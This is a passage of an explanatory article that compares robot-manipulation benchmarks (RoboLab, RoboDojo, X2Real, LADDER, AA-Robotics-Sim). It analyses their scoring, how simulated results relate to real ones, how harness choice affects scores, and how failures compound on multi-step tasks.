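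Its published scores are not always comparable either. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) ran 15% of the tasks, once each. Those 1,506 trials give a margin of error of roughly two points either way, which is as large as the lead *ΔWAM* reports.

### Training on real robots, testing in simulation

RoboLab, which a team led by NVIDIA released in April 2026, separates training from testing. The policies in its first study learned from the DROID recordings of real robot arms and were run in the simulator only for testing, so they could not have memorised the simulated scenes.

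A developer makes a test by picking from about 300 objects, arranging them on a table and writing an instruction with a goal that the simulator can check. The robot, cameras and lighting are separate settings, so the same task can test different robots. Making a test takes minutes, which should help NVIDIA replace tasks that have become too easy.

A language model can also create scenes. Given a theme such as "messy counter", it chooses objects and specifies how to arrange them, for instance with an apple on a plate. Another program converts the arrangement into coordinates and simulates the physics for 300 steps. If anything moves more than about two centimetres, the language model receives an error message, for example that the apple fell off the plate, and revises the scene. But the benchmark's own 120 tasks are handmade.

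*RoboLab* calculates difficulty as follows:

difficulty = number of subtasks + weight of the hardest skill

The weight is 0 for recognising an object, 1 for spatial relations, 2 for procedures such as stacking, and 3 for turning objects over or handling moving ones. Putting a red bowl in a bin has one subtask and needs only recognition, so it scores 1. Standing three fallen mugs upright has three subtasks and a weight of 3, so it scores 6. Scores up to 2 count as simple, 3 and 4 as moderate, and anything higher as complex. The benchmark has 64 simple, 39 moderate and 17 complex tasks. The formula reflects the designers' view of what should be hard, which does not always match how robots perform. For example, π0.5 did slightly better on the moderate tasks (31.5%) than on the simple ones (29.7%).

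The simulator also records when the gripper takes the wrong object, drops something or hits an obstacle. Each task has a vague, a standard and a specific instruction. With vague instructions, π0.5's success rate fell from 28.0% to 15.3%.

To find out which conditions matter most, the team moved the cameras by random amounts in two easy tasks. They then trained a neural network to estimate p(θ | success), the distribution of camera displacements θ among successful trials. If successes cluster near zero displacement, the policy depends on that camera being in its usual place. Successes clustered this way for the wrist camera but were more spread out for the camera beside the arm. π0.5 succeeded in 60% of trials when the wrist camera moved and in 85% when the camera beside the arm moved. It succeeded at least 90% of the time under every lighting change, while π0 never succeeded with strong shadows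 or an overexposed image. Because the tests covered only two tasks, with few trials per condition, these figures are better for finding weaknesses than for estimating how often those weaknesses would matter in a home.

### RoboLab's leaderboard

The table shows part of NVIDIA's leaderboard as it stood on 13 November 2026.

| Policy | Successes / trials | Success rate | Score | Speed (cm/s) | Smoothness |
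|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMP1 | 2,579 / 3,000 | 86.0% | 93.5 | 8.08 | −5.05 |
| SenseNova-RoboRSI | 685 / 1,200 | 57.1% | 69.9 | 5.48 | −4.04 |
| Lakeside | 1,531 / 3,000 | 51.0% | 65.3 | 7.10 | −4.84 |
| Cosmos3-Nano-Policy | 441 / 1,200 | 36.8% | 51.9 | 7.13 | −5.99 |
| π0.5 | 336 / 1,200 | 28.0% | 43.4 | 5.35 | −8.34 |
| DreamZero | 308 / 1,200 | 25.7% | 39.8 | 3.64 | −6.41 |
| π0 | 60 / 1,200 | 5.0% | 12.2 | 4.18 | −9.49 |

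Most policies ran 10 trials of each task, but AMP1 and Lakeside ran 25. The score gives partial credit, and the speed is the gripper's average. To measure smoothness, the software splits the gripper's changing speed into slow and fast fluctuations and measures the length of the resulting curve. Jerky movement makes the curve longer and the smoothness score more negative. By this measure, SenseNova-RoboRSI moves more smoothly than π0.5. Other columns list each model's size, memory requirement and types of sensor input.

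Partial credit can make harder tasks look easier. AMP1 completes 86.8% of trials on simple tasks and 79.1% on complex ones, but with partial credit it scores 93.3 on the simple tasks and 95.1 on the complex ones. A complex task has more steps, so a robot that fails at one of them has usually earned credit for several others.

π0.5 was the best policy in the April study, so the top success rate has tripled in seven months. At 86.0%, RoboLab is not far from saturation at the top, although the second-placed system is almost 30 points behind. NVIDIA labels the two leaders "Agentic LM", which suggests language models acting through a harness. AMP1 also receives depth measurements, which π0.5 does not. The leaderboard thus compares whole systems with different information, and the rise is not a like-for-like measure of better movement control. NVIDIA has paused new submissions while it revises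 the process.

### Does the simulated ranking match the real one?

According to the leaderboard page, policies rank in RoboLab "as they do in the real world", based on a strong correlation with RoboArena's ratings. The evidence published in *RoboLab* covers four policies, which both benchmarks rank in the same order: π0.5, π0-FAST, π0 and a version of PaliGemma.

The statistic is Spearman's rank correlation. For each policy, one takes the difference *d* between its two ranks, and then computes

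ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

where *n* is the number of policies. If every rank matches, all the differences are zero and ρ is 1, as it was here. But four policies can stand in only 24 orders, so a random ranking would match RoboArena's about once in 24 tries. The last two policies were also close on RoboLab, with 60 and 41 successes in 1,200 trials. If a repeat swapped them, ρ would drop to 1 − 6 × 2 / (4 × 15) = 0.8.

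The team also calculated Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and got 0.68. Under the usual statistical assumptions, four pairs of unrelated numbers would give a value at least that high about one time in six.

RoboArena's June ratings also agree with RoboLab in placing Cosmos3-Nano-Policy above DreamZero. RoboLab can therefore probably distinguish a much better VLA from a much worse one. The four-policy check provides no evidence about the language-model systems that now rank highest. A simulator's clean images and depth readings may help those systems more than real ones would.

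Even a perfect match in ranks would not mean that the success rates agree. The following numbers are invented:

| Policy | Simulator | Real kitchen | Real workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 85% | 12% |
| B | 16% | 80% | 6% |
| C | 5% | 45% | 2% |
| D | 3% | 10% | 1% |

The simulator ranks the policies correctly for both places, so ρ is 1 each time. But Policy A works far better in the kitchen than the simulator predicts, and far worse in the workshop. A high Pearson correlation doesn't rule out such errors either. It is above 0.99 between the simulator and the workshop, because the real success rates there are a nearly constant fraction of the simulated ones. A developer could rely on this simulator to choose among the four policies, but it wouldn't show an owner how often A will fail.

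Since RoboArena's ratings are only relative, checking the success rates themselves would take the same tasks on real and simulated robots.

### RobotArena ∞ and X2Real

RobotArena ∞ builds its simulated scenes from videos of real robots. Software first estimates the camera's position by adjusting a model of the arm until it lines up with the video. One AI model then identifies the objects and estimates their physical properties, another turns each object into a three-dimensional shape, and a third program fills in the background behind them. Finally, the software adjusts the arm's controller gains, K_p and K_d, until the simulated arm follows the recorded path. This produces many more scenes than people could build by hand, but each step can add errors.

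Jangir and colleagues tested six policies in about a hundred such scenes and many altered versions of them. Online workers made 8,749 comparisons between pairs of simulated attempts, and a Gemini model separately scored progress. The two resulting rankings of the policies were identical. This supports using an AI judge in place of people, but both judges watched only simulated robots, so their agreement is not evidence about whether simulated results predict real performance.

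The comparison with physical robots covered only one task, putting a carrot on a plate, and three policies. Two policies succeeded both in simulation and on physical robots, and the third failed to grasp the carrot in either. The result is encouraging but very limited. The team argues that accurately recreating many of the filmed scenes would be extremely difficult, and that the benchmark is meant to avoid this work.

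The choice of scenes also affects the scores. All the policies did much better in four scenes from SIMPLER, an earlier benchmark, than in 70 new scenes based on the same collection of videos. A close match with reality in a handful of scenes may therefore be weak evidence of a close match across a broader set.

X2Real, published in September 2026, includes a more detailed check against a real robot. X Square Robot copied eight real tasks into the simulator, matching the lights, objects and robot by hand. The company also replayed recorded movements and tuned the controller gains K_p and K_d until the simulated arm stayed within millimetres of the real one. It then trained one policy, Wall-OSS-0.5, entirely on real demonstrations and tested it both in the simulator and on the real robot.

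X2Real's headline correlation of 0.84 is for partial-credit scores, and the correlation for success rates is 0.74. With only eight tasks, an approximate 95% interval around 0.74 runs from 0.07 to 0.95. X2Real compared these tasks for one policy, which shows whether tasks that are easy in reality are also easy in the simulator, while RoboLab compared four policies over a whole benchmark. A simulator could do well on one of these comparisons and badly on the other.

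Simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.96 on the five easier tasks, but they differed widely on a harder one. In one of the easier tasks, the robot put a spoon in a bowl in 100% of real trials and 80% of simulated ones, although in the simulator it often needed repeated attempts to pick up the spoon. In the harder task, it placed a pair of glasses on a stand in 70% of real trials and none of the simulated ones, so a company that relied on the simulator would have rejected a policy that usually worked. After a failed first attempt, the simulated glasses could fold up into a position the policy had not encountered in training, so trying again did not help.

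Unlike in the eight-task comparison, developers train their policies on simulated demonstrations before taking X2Real's main benchmark. To discourage memorisation, X Square Robot recorded the demonstrations in a plain green booth and also tests the policies with other backgrounds, objects and layouts. Its own policy, wall-oss-preview, did best of the four tested, completing 53.9% of trials in conditions like those in training and 34.3% in new ones. The eight-task comparison used a policy with no simulated training, so it cannot show how well these scores would carry over to a real robot.

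## RoboDojo: how the choice of tasks and control software changes the winner

Researchers from Hong Kong, Berkeley, Tsinghua and other universities released RoboDojo in July 2026. It has simulated and physical tests that use different tasks, whereas X Square Robot copied real tasks into its simulator so that it could compare the results task by task. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the simulator to quickly find a policy's weaknesses and the physical tests to check whether it can cope with real contact, noisy cameras and imprecise motors.

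### Five groups of simulated tasks

The simulated part has 42 tasks, in five groups, for a pair of robot arms on a table. The generalization tasks test whether a policy can repeat what it has learned in a changed scene. Half of these trials use new backgrounds, lighting and objects, with up to 25 pieces of clutter. The precision tasks include inserting tubes into narrow holes. In the long tasks, the robot must complete a series of steps, such as sorting several objects, and may have to pass an object from one arm to the other.

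The memory tasks require the robot to remember something it can no longer see. In one, a conveyor belt carries an object out of sight, and the robot must later pick out a matching one. The open tasks require skills from the training data but give instructions that were not in it.

The team trained 30 policies on 100 demonstrations of each task outside the open group. It then tested each policy in 50 trials per task, and usually repeated this for three separately trained copies of the policy. For comparison, three experts steered the same simulated arms with virtual-reality equipment. The table shows the best policy in each group.

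| Group | Tasks | Best policy | Its success rate | Its partial-credit score | Experts' success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 12 | Spatial Forcing | 9.3% | 14.1 | 87.8% |
| Precision | 8 | X-VLA | 12.0% | 18.3 | 64.0% |
| Long tasks | 8 | Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA | 14.9% | 25.7 | 74.3% |
| Memory | 6 | Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA | 12.1% | 13.4 | 74.3% |
| Open instructions | 8 | π0.5 | 1.7% | 2.0 | 79.8% |

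The gap between the two measures is widest for the long tasks, where policies often finished some of the steps and then failed. The two measures are close in the memory and open groups, so policies that did not finish usually scored very low. The experts' results show that the tasks are possible, but not that they are easy, because each expert had more than 1,000 hours of practice in simulation and had helped record the training data.

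Scores fell sharply when the scene was changed. Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA's partial-credit score on the generalization tasks dropped from 22.0 in their standard form to 1.6 in the altered scenes. Spatial Forcing, which builds on π0.5 and adds training in three-dimensional layout, dropped from 21.3 to 7.0. In a precision task with a key, many policies failed to pass the key from one arm to the other or line it up, but still made the insertion movement.

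These rates are far below those on older tests. OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 97.1% of trials on LIBERO's original tasks but averaged 0.02% on RoboDojo, while π0 scored 94.2% on LIBERO and 1.5% on RoboDojo. Harder tasks explain only part of the gap, because RoboDojo also uses two arms and different training data.

### How the overall score works

RoboDojo's overall figure is the average of its five group averages. This keeps the largest group from dominating, but it gives tasks unequal weight. Each of the 12 generalization tasks counts for 1.7% of the total, and each of the 6 memory tasks counts for 3.3%.

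Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA ranked first in July with an average success rate of 8.8%, followed by Spatial Forcing with 8.0%. Its lead came from the six memory tasks, where it succeeded 12.1% of the time, compared with 4.1% for Spatial Forcing. Without those tasks, Spatial Forcing would have led, 9.0% to 8.0%.

The ranking can also depend on whether unfinished attempts count. The policy X-WAM scored higher than Xiaomi-Robotics-0 on partial credit (7.7 to 6.9) but completed fewer trials (3.8% to 4.2%). The public table lists policies in order of partial credit.

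### Eighteen physical tasks and one connection

The physical part uses three models of two-armed robot, the ARX X5, the Piper and the Piper X, with six tasks for each. A standard frame fixes the positions of the arms, cameras and lights. Before each trial, the operator moves the objects until the live camera image lines up with a stored picture of the starting layout overlaid on it. Three evaluators score the recording without knowing which policy they are watching, and the trial's score is the average of their scores.

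As in RoboArena, developers run the policy on their own server, which exchanges data with the test site through software called XPolicyLab. The same connection works for the simulator, so developers need to adapt a policy only once.

This makes it practical to test many policies, but it doesn't guarantee that each performs at its best. Chen and colleagues trained the 30 policies themselves, and poorly chosen training settings could lower a policy's score. Spirit v1.5 completed 0.14% of simulated trials and one of 180 physical trials, although a model from the same company, Spirit AI, had led RoboChallenge in January with a success rate above 50%. The tasks, robots and training all differed, and the two scores alone aren't enough to tell which difference mattered most.

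To earn a verified place on the leaderboard, a developer must release its model and code and pass a check on hidden layouts. Companies that keep their models secret can still use RoboDojo privately. These requirements may help explain why the public list contains so few of the leading American models.

### Results on the physical robots

RoboDojo's physical test included ten policies, with 180 trials each. π0.5 came first, with a success rate of 12.8% and a partial-credit score of 22.9. InternVLA-A1 came second, with a success rate of 7.2% and a partial-credit score of 12.0. Expert operators, who moved the robot by guiding a second, identical pair of arms, completed every task.

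π0.5 succeeded in 21.7% of trials on the Piper and 3.3% on the Piper X. Since each robot had its own six tasks, this does not show that the Piper X is harder to control. A policy called DM0 completed almost none of its simulated trials and none of its physical ones. Its failures were more serious on real hardware, where its erratic movements needed close supervision and sometimes intervention.

The simulated results were a rough guide to the physical ones. InternVLA-A1 was only 17th in simulation, while X-VLA was fourth in simulation and fifth of the ten on the physical robots. Ranking the ten policies by partial credit in each part gives a Spearman correlation of 0.58. Two unrelated rankings of ten policies would agree this well about one time in twenty. A closer match would be surprising, because the two parts use different tasks and the team did not design them to test the sim-to-real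 gap.

Overall success rates changed little when three policies went through all 18 physical tasks three times, with a standard deviation of at most 1.3 percentage points. Results on individual tasks varied more. The standard frame and stored layouts probably account for much of the overall stability, so the repeats provide little evidence about how a policy would do with the objects in new places.

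### GPT-6 Astra's brief lead

Until the summer of 2026, general language models were poor at moving robot arms directly. Understanding Robots reports that in Anthropic's tests on LIBERO that July, the best general model, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded 5.5% of the time. A specialized VLA called MolmoAct scored 86%.

GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, was much better. Robocurve's co-founder Jay Chooi said the success rate on one Robocurve task, putting a block in a bowl, was 5% with Claude Fable 5 and 95% with Astra. That month Astra also took first place on RoboDojo's simulation leaderboard, ahead of π0.5.

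Understanding Robots looked at the individual tasks and found that Astra's performance was uneven. Astra did extremely well on tasks that required reasoning but only simple movements, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, and it struggled with precise movements. The best specialized policies were more precise but could not handle the variety of instructions. Astra led because enough of the 42 tasks depended on its strengths, and adding a couple more tasks of the kind it did poorly on might have put another policy first.

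RoboDojo's scoring would let a system like this rank high by doing well on the open tasks alone. Those tasks make up a fifth of the total, and in July no policy completed even 2% of them. A system that completed half of the open trials and failed everything else would average 10%, more than the July leader's 8.8%.

### Adding precision tasks to the average

Suppose Policy A is good at working out what to do and Policy B is good at precise movements. The success rates below are invented, but the group sizes come from RoboDojo.

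| Group | Tasks | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 12 | 20% | 20% |
| Precision | 8 | 0% | 40% |
| Long tasks | 8 | 20% | 20% |
| Memory | 6 | 20% | 10% |
| Open instructions | 8 | 40% | 0% |
| Average of 42 tasks | | 20.0% | 18.6% |
| Average of five groups | | 20.0% | 18.0% |

Policy A leads by either method. Suppose the designers now add two precision tasks, and each policy averages the same on them as on the existing eight. The average over all 44 tasks becomes 19.1% for A and 19.5% for B, so B takes first place although neither policy has changed.

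Averaging by group prevents this reversal. Precision still counts for one-fifth of the overall score, each policy's precision average is unchanged, and A stays ahead by 20% to 18%. But if B always succeeds at the two new tasks and A never does, B's precision average rises from 40% to 52% and its overall average to 20.4%, just enough to win. The designers could also reverse the order without adding tasks, by splitting precision into two groups, one for insertion and one for alignment. If each policy had the same average in both groups, B would lead by 21.7% to 16.7%.

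The result depends on the weight *w* given to precision. Outside that group, A averages 25% and B averages 12.5%, so with equal weights for the other four groups the overall averages are

A = 25 × (1 − w)

B = 12.5 × (1 − w) + 40 × w

A leads as long as *w* is below 12.5/52.5, or about 24%. RoboDojo's equal weights put it at 20%.

The right weights depend on what the robot is for. A factory that wants a robot to plug in chargers should give precision far more than a fifth of the weight, and may want to ignore the open tasks. Someone who wants a helper that understands unusual requests would give the open tasks more weight and precision less. Both readers can calculate their own average from the scores for each group, but not from the overall rank.

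### Two separate leaderboards

RoboDojo has since split its simulated leaderboard. Understanding Robots reports that the leaderboard now lists VLAs and world models separately from systems in which a language model such as Astra acts as an agent.

Success rates don't show how fast a system works or whether it needs an internet connection. The two types of system work at very different speeds. The VLA π0 takes 73 milliseconds to produce a second's worth of movement, whereas Astra pauses for seconds before a single movement. In August, Robocurve had Claude Opus 5 put a block in a bowl covered with paper. It succeeded by controlling the robot directly, but took seven minutes, compared with about seven seconds for a specialized model. Astra is also too large to run on board a robot, so it stops working if the internet connection fails.

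Separate lists make comparisons within each type fairer, but the order within a list still depends on how much each group of tasks counts. For example, two VLAs, Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA and Spatial Forcing, would swap places if the memory group were left out. A list of language models also has to account for the software through which they act.

### Robocurve's retest

Robocurve ran its own version of RoboDojo's physical test, RoboDojo-RC. The first tier was the six easiest tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra attempted them through two harnesses, with 120 trials in each. It scored 66% through Inspect Robots, Robocurve's own harness, and 97% through Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing and running code.

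These are graded scores that include partial credit, not success rates. The 31-point gap between the harnesses is too large to be chance. Its margin of error would be about nine points even if every trial earned either full marks or none, which is when graded scores vary most for a given average.

Inspect Robots is an open-source program for testing many kinds of controller in the same way. Robocurve says in its Y Combinator profile that the program works with more than 260 language models and, through XPolicyLab, with 40 VLAs. It also keeps a full record of each run. This breadth helps comparisons, but a general set of commands may not suit every model. In the original set-up with Astra, the arm repeatedly had to wait for another model response before it could continue.

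Robocurve later retired the benchmark. With one system already at 97%, the six tasks had little room left to separate better ones.

### Better controls for the same model

In a follow-up experiment that helps to explain the gap, Robocurve added tools developed with Codex to its own controls. The tools let Astra change the speed of a movement and send several commands at once. Astra had to stand three bottles upright with physical arms, with the same limit on model calls for both sets of controls. Laurente-Ticong gives the results.

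| | Original controls | Modified controls |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Median time | 16.6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Average model cost per attempt | $164.34 | $12.72 |

With only ten attempts, the true success rate with the modified controls could be as low as 69%. But if the controls made no difference, the chance of all five failures happening with the original ones would be only about one in sixty. Including failed attempts, each success cost about $329 with the original controls, 26 times as much as with the modified ones.

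Because the number of calls is limited, the controls could affect success as well as speed. Suppose each of three bottles needs 30 small movements and the model may make 60 calls. With one movement per call, it runs out of calls after the second bottle. If it sends five movements at a time, it needs 18 calls for all three.

Fewer calls may also explain why the cost fell by a factor of 13 when the time fell by a factor of four. A language model usually processes the record of earlier images and commands again at each call. If every call adds one page to the record, the model processes 1 + 2 + … + 40 = 820 pages over 40 calls, but only 55 over ten. A quarter of the calls would then cost about a fifteenth as much. Providers often charge less for text that the model has already processed, which would make the saving smaller.

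A model that sends several commands at once gets no new picture between them, so if a bottle slips after the first movement, the arm may carry out the remaining ones in the wrong place. Anthropic found that language models still fail at tasks that need long plans without feedback. A good harness therefore lets the model move the arm quickly through open space and gives it new pictures more often when the gripper is close to an object.

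Astra was slow even with the modified controls. On a similar bottle task in RoboDojo's physical test, which used a different set-up, π0.5 took about 43 seconds per trial, including the time to put the bottles back. π0.5 succeeded in 5 of 10 trials.

### What a low score can show

Each of these scores measures a model, a harness and a robot together. Someone who saw only the 66% from Inspect Robots would have concluded that Astra was unreliable at six easy tasks, but the same model could score 97% with other software. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, unless the evaluators have tried hard to find a harness that suits it. A high score is stronger evidence of what the system can do, though a buyer with a different harness may not be able to reproduce it.

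Control software also affects scores outside robotics. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games for AI systems, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' default control software, or harness, and 99.9% with one that OpenAI designed. The programmer Simon Willison explains that OpenAI's harness keeps the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long sessions. The test cost $19,000 with OpenAI's harness, compared with $26,000 with the default.

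Evaluators comparing two models should at least run both in the same harness, though it may still suit one model better, as Codex may suit OpenAI's. Running each model in the best harness available for it comes closer to measuring what each can do, but the result then also depends on how much work went into each harness.

Changing the harness can distort a trend in the same way. Suppose an old model scores 40% with an old harness and a new model scores 90% with a new one. Either change could have caused the 50-point rise, so the evaluators also test the other two combinations. If the old model scores 50% with the new harness and the new model scores 60% with the old one, no single figure describes the model's improvement, which is 20 points with the old harness and 40 with the new one.

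Anthropic saw a related pattern in its own robot tests. New models improved on their predecessors most consistently when they gave high-level commands and left the detailed movements to other software. When they controlled the robot's movements directly, only some were clearly better. A benchmark with high-level commands would therefore show steadier progress than one with direct control, even if both tested the same models.

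## AA-Robotics, LADDER and Robots' Last Exam: language models on tasks with many steps

In SayCan, Google's system of 2022, the language model only chose among skills that engineers had prepared, such as "pick up the sponge" or "go to the kitchen". At every step, SayCan gave each skill a score:

score = P(the skill is a useful next step) × P(the skill succeeds from here)

The language model estimated the probability that a skill was useful. A *value function*, a separate model trained on robot data, estimated the probability that the skill would succeed. Suppose someone asks a robot beside a table to wipe it, and the sponge is in the kitchen. With invented numbers, the language model might rate "pick up the sponge" at 0.6 and "go to the kitchen" at 0.3. The value function might give the robot a 0.05 chance of picking up a sponge in another room and a 0.9 chance of reaching the kitchen. Multiplying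 the two probabilities for each skill gives scores of 0.03 and 0.27, so the robot goes to the kitchen.

*Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026) reports a planning accuracy of 84% for SayCan. A good plan could still fail if the robot dropped an object, and plans could include only skills prepared in advance. A later system, Inner Monologue, gave the language model descriptions of the scene so that it could change the plan after a failure.

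### Looking, moving and looking again

Today's best language models can control a robot without prepared skills. GPT-Policy, a harness from 2026, gives a model tools to move the gripper, open or close it, find where a point in the picture lies in space, and end the attempt.

To put a carrot on a plate, the model looks at the camera image and picks a pixel on the carrot. A depth camera measures how far away that point is, and the software works out its position:

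sideways distance = depth × (pixels from the image centre) / focal length

If the carrot is 60 cm away and appears 100 pixels to the right of the centre, and the camera's focal length is 600 pixels, the carrot lies 10 cm to the right. The model sends the gripper there, closes it and gets a new picture. If the carrot is still on the table, the model can pick a different point and try again.

Other harnesses have the model write a program. In CaP-X, a benchmark for this approach, the model combines building blocks such as "find this object" and "move the gripper here" into Python code, runs it, and compares pictures from before and after. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) notes that success rates in CaP-X depend on which building blocks the designers supply. But according to The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human-designed building blocks*, an agent limited to low-level blocks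 matched or beat human-written code on four of seven tasks.

### A humanoid that plays the piano but can't do laundry

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis previewed AA-Robotics v0.1, in which language models control physical robot arms in its laboratory. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) presents the next test, AA-Robotics-Sim v0.1, released a month later. The simulation uses a Unitree G1 humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Models write and run code to direct the robot, while a separate controller keeps it balanced.

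Each of the nine tested models gets five practice runs at a task, each in a new scene, and then keeps only the files it wrote, such as notes and code. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts, starting each time from a fresh copy of those files. The model therefore can't learn from one scored attempt to the next, and the score partly reflects how useful its notes were.

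Three of the ten tasks require the model to work out an answer and then carry it out physically: playing a given melody on a toy piano, making a checkmating move on a chessboard, and adding a number on an abacus. Others involve putting a box on a shelf, loading a dishwasher or washing machine, fitting a part onto a cart, and pouring water. In the navigation task, the robot must walk through a warehouse without moving any packages.

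GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 71.0, and completed 61 of its 100 attempts. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 57.5 and completed 43, and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 53.7 and completed 41. The other six models Laurente-Ticong lists scored between 48.2 (Claude Opus 5.5) and 29.1 (Claude Fable 5.1). Since a full success earns 100 points, Astra's 39 unfinished attempts must have averaged about 26 points each.

Astra succeeded in every attempt at the piano, abacus, cart and navigation tasks, which account for 40 of its 61 successes, but in only 21 of 60 attempts at the other six tasks. All nine models succeeded in every navigation attempt, partly because of the balance controller.

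Every model did badly at loading the dishwasher and the washing machine. Together, the nine models put five dishes in the rack in 90 attempts, and in a separate trial with a breakable dish, seven of them broke it at least once. The laundry task counts as a success only if every piece is in the drum, and no model ended an attempt with even one piece there. The robot was therefore failing before the length of the task mattered.

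The main problem seems to be grasping. In every successful attempt to put the box on the shelf, the robot squeezed it between its palms without closing its fingers around it, which probably wouldn't work for a shirt. All ten tasks use the same robot and harness, so the contrast between the piano and laundry tasks is good evidence that a model can work out what to do and still be unable to pick things up. But the results come from a simulator, and simulators handle cloth poorly, so a real robot might do better or worse with the laundry.

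### How small failures add up

Even a robot that usually grasps an object successfully may rarely finish a long task. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, the probability of completing *n* steps in a row is

P(all steps succeed) = pⁿ

Suppose a robot completes a third of its nine-step tasks, and each step has the same independent probability p of success. Then p⁹ = 1/3, so p is about 88.5%. To complete 90% of the tasks, the robot would need to succeed at 98.8% of steps, which means cutting its failure rate per step from 11.5% to 1.2%, or by a factor of about ten.

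This makes success on single steps a poor guide to usefulness. Raising a robot's success rate from 95% to 99% per step might look like a small gain in a test of single steps, but it would raise success on ten-step tasks from 60% to 90%.

However, real steps are rarely independent. One mistake can spoil later steps, for example if the arm knocks the carrot under the plate. That makes long tasks harder than the formula predicts. Conditions shared by all the steps in a task, such as lighting, have the opposite effect. Suppose a robot succeeds at 99% of steps in bright rooms and 70% in dim ones, and does half of its tasks in each. Its average is 84.5% per step, so the formula predicts that it will complete 22% of nine-step tasks. But it completes 91% of them in the bright rooms and 4% in the dim ones, or 48% overall, because the failures are concentrated in the dim rooms and so ruin fewer tasks.

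### LADDER: the same task, made longer

To measure the effect of task length, an evaluator has to add steps without making each one harder. *LADDER* (2026) does this in simulation, with scenes based on RoboLab, RobotArena ∞ and SIMPLER. In each step, the robot picks up one object and puts it somewhere. The benchmark starts with an instruction such as "put the carrot on the plate", then adds a step for the spoon, and so on up to ten steps. The objects stay the same size, and the container grows so that everything fits. The developers wrote scripts that complete every task, which shows that the objects are within reach.

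Each system makes 2,024 attempts across 145 tasks. The table shows results from the SIMPLER scenes for a VLA similar to π0, which received the whole instruction at once, and for GPT-6 Astra using GPT-Policy. Beside each result, it gives the rate that the formula predicts from that system's success on one step.

| Steps | VLA | Predicted | GPT-6 Astra | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.6% | | 85.4% | |
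| 2 | 28.1% | 80% | 87.0% | 73% |
| 3 | 6.0% | 72% | 75.0% | 62% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 64% | 63.7% | 53% |
| 5 | 0.0% | 58% | 48.8% | 45% |
| 6 | 0.0% | 52% | 58.3% | 39% |

The VLA was slightly better than Astra at one step but fell far below the prediction at two. Chance can't explain the shortfall, even with only 48 one-step attempts. If the VLA's true one-step rate was as low as 78%, the formula would still predict 61% for two steps. Compounding therefore accounts for only a small part of the drop. Across all three sets of scenes, the specialised policies completed 0.5% of tasks with eight to ten steps.

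Astra did better than predicted at every length, but the evidence that the difference is real is weaker. Its true success rate on one step could plausibly be as high as 93%, and the formula would then give 64% for six steps. The longer tasks also include different kinds of instruction, which may be why Astra did better at six steps than at five.

The specialised policies look much better when they get partial credit. On the ten-step tasks based on RoboLab, such as putting away fruit, π0.5 completed 60.3% of the steps but only 6.2% of the tasks.

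### What the specialised policies lacked

These policies learned mostly from demonstrations of short tasks, so their training included few long instructions. *LADDER* tests whether long instructions are the problem by having a language model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, split each one into single steps, without changing the VLAs. The table shows the share of all tasks completed with each kind of help.

| What the VLA receives | Tasks completed |
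|---|---|
| The whole instruction | 11.0% |
| One step at a time | 21.7% |
| One step at a time, with checks from camera images and retries | 25.0% |
| One step at a time, with perfect checks and retries | 29.6% |

Splitting the instruction into single steps roughly doubles the success rate, so misreading long instructions causes part of the sharp drop. The gain is clearest in tasks such as "put everything except the eggplant on the plate", where success rose from 0.6% to 39.9%.

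The perfect checks come from the simulator, which has the true position of every object. Since 70% of tasks fail even then, better planning and checking alone would not make these VLAs reliable. Recordings of the failures show arms wandering without reaching the object.

*LADDER* introduces PSP-Agent, a system that replaces the VLA with ready-made tools for picking, placing and pushing. It completed 40.1% of tasks with the same Gemini model. GPT-Policy with Astra had the highest completion rate, at 62.0%. Both systems received exact depth measurements from the simulator, which the VLAs did not use, so they had an advantage besides their different method of control. GPT-Policy and PSP-Agent also used different language models, so the 22-point gap between them reflects both the model and the harness.

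The result also doesn't reflect how slow Astra is, because the simulation pauses while a model computes. Objects can't roll away in the meantime. *LADDER* describes the budgets that some of the systems needed as impractical.

### Noticing a mistake and trying again

Retries can make a large difference to long tasks. In the nine-step example, the robot succeeded at 88.5% of steps and a third of tasks. If it notices every failure and gets one more attempt with the same chance of success, each step now fails only when both attempts do:

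P(step succeeds) = 1 − (1 − 0.885)² ≈ 98.7%

Over nine steps, this gives a success rate of about 89%. One retry per step therefore raises the success rate as much as cutting the failure rate per attempt nearly tenfold.

But the robot has to notice the failure. *LADDER* showed language models single images from the simulator and asked whether a step was complete. Astra recognised 86.4% of unfinished steps as unfinished. If a robot caught only that share of its failures, its success rate over nine steps would be about 78%.

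The opposite error is also a problem. Astra recognised only 71.1% of finished steps as finished, and Gemini 3.7 Flash 59.4%. A robot that wrongly concludes that the carrot is not on the plate may go back for it and knock it off. PSP-Agent's instructions warn the language model about this. They also tell it to trust the movement software's report when an object goes into a bin, out of the camera's view, and to trust the camera image when the object belongs on an open plate.

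Planning was easier for the language models than keeping track of the scene. Gemini 3.7 Flash broke 93.1% of instructions into the right steps. On *LADDER*'s questions about every step in an image, the same model got all the answers right for 70.8% of images, the best result of the ten models tested. Astra did so for 53.2%. SayCan's 84% planning accuracy was a notable result in 2022, but planning is no longer the main obstacle in tasks like these.

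Retrying also helps only if the next attempt has a real chance of success. When a VLA fails because it can't find the spoon from a certain angle, trying again from the same angle usually fails too. With checks from camera images, the VLAs had completed 42.1% of all steps halfway through the available time and 49.5% by the end. The second half added little because most of the remaining failures kept recurring. Astra can change its approach between attempts, for instance by aiming for a different part of the object, which may be why it held up better on long tasks.

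### The same comparison on physical robots

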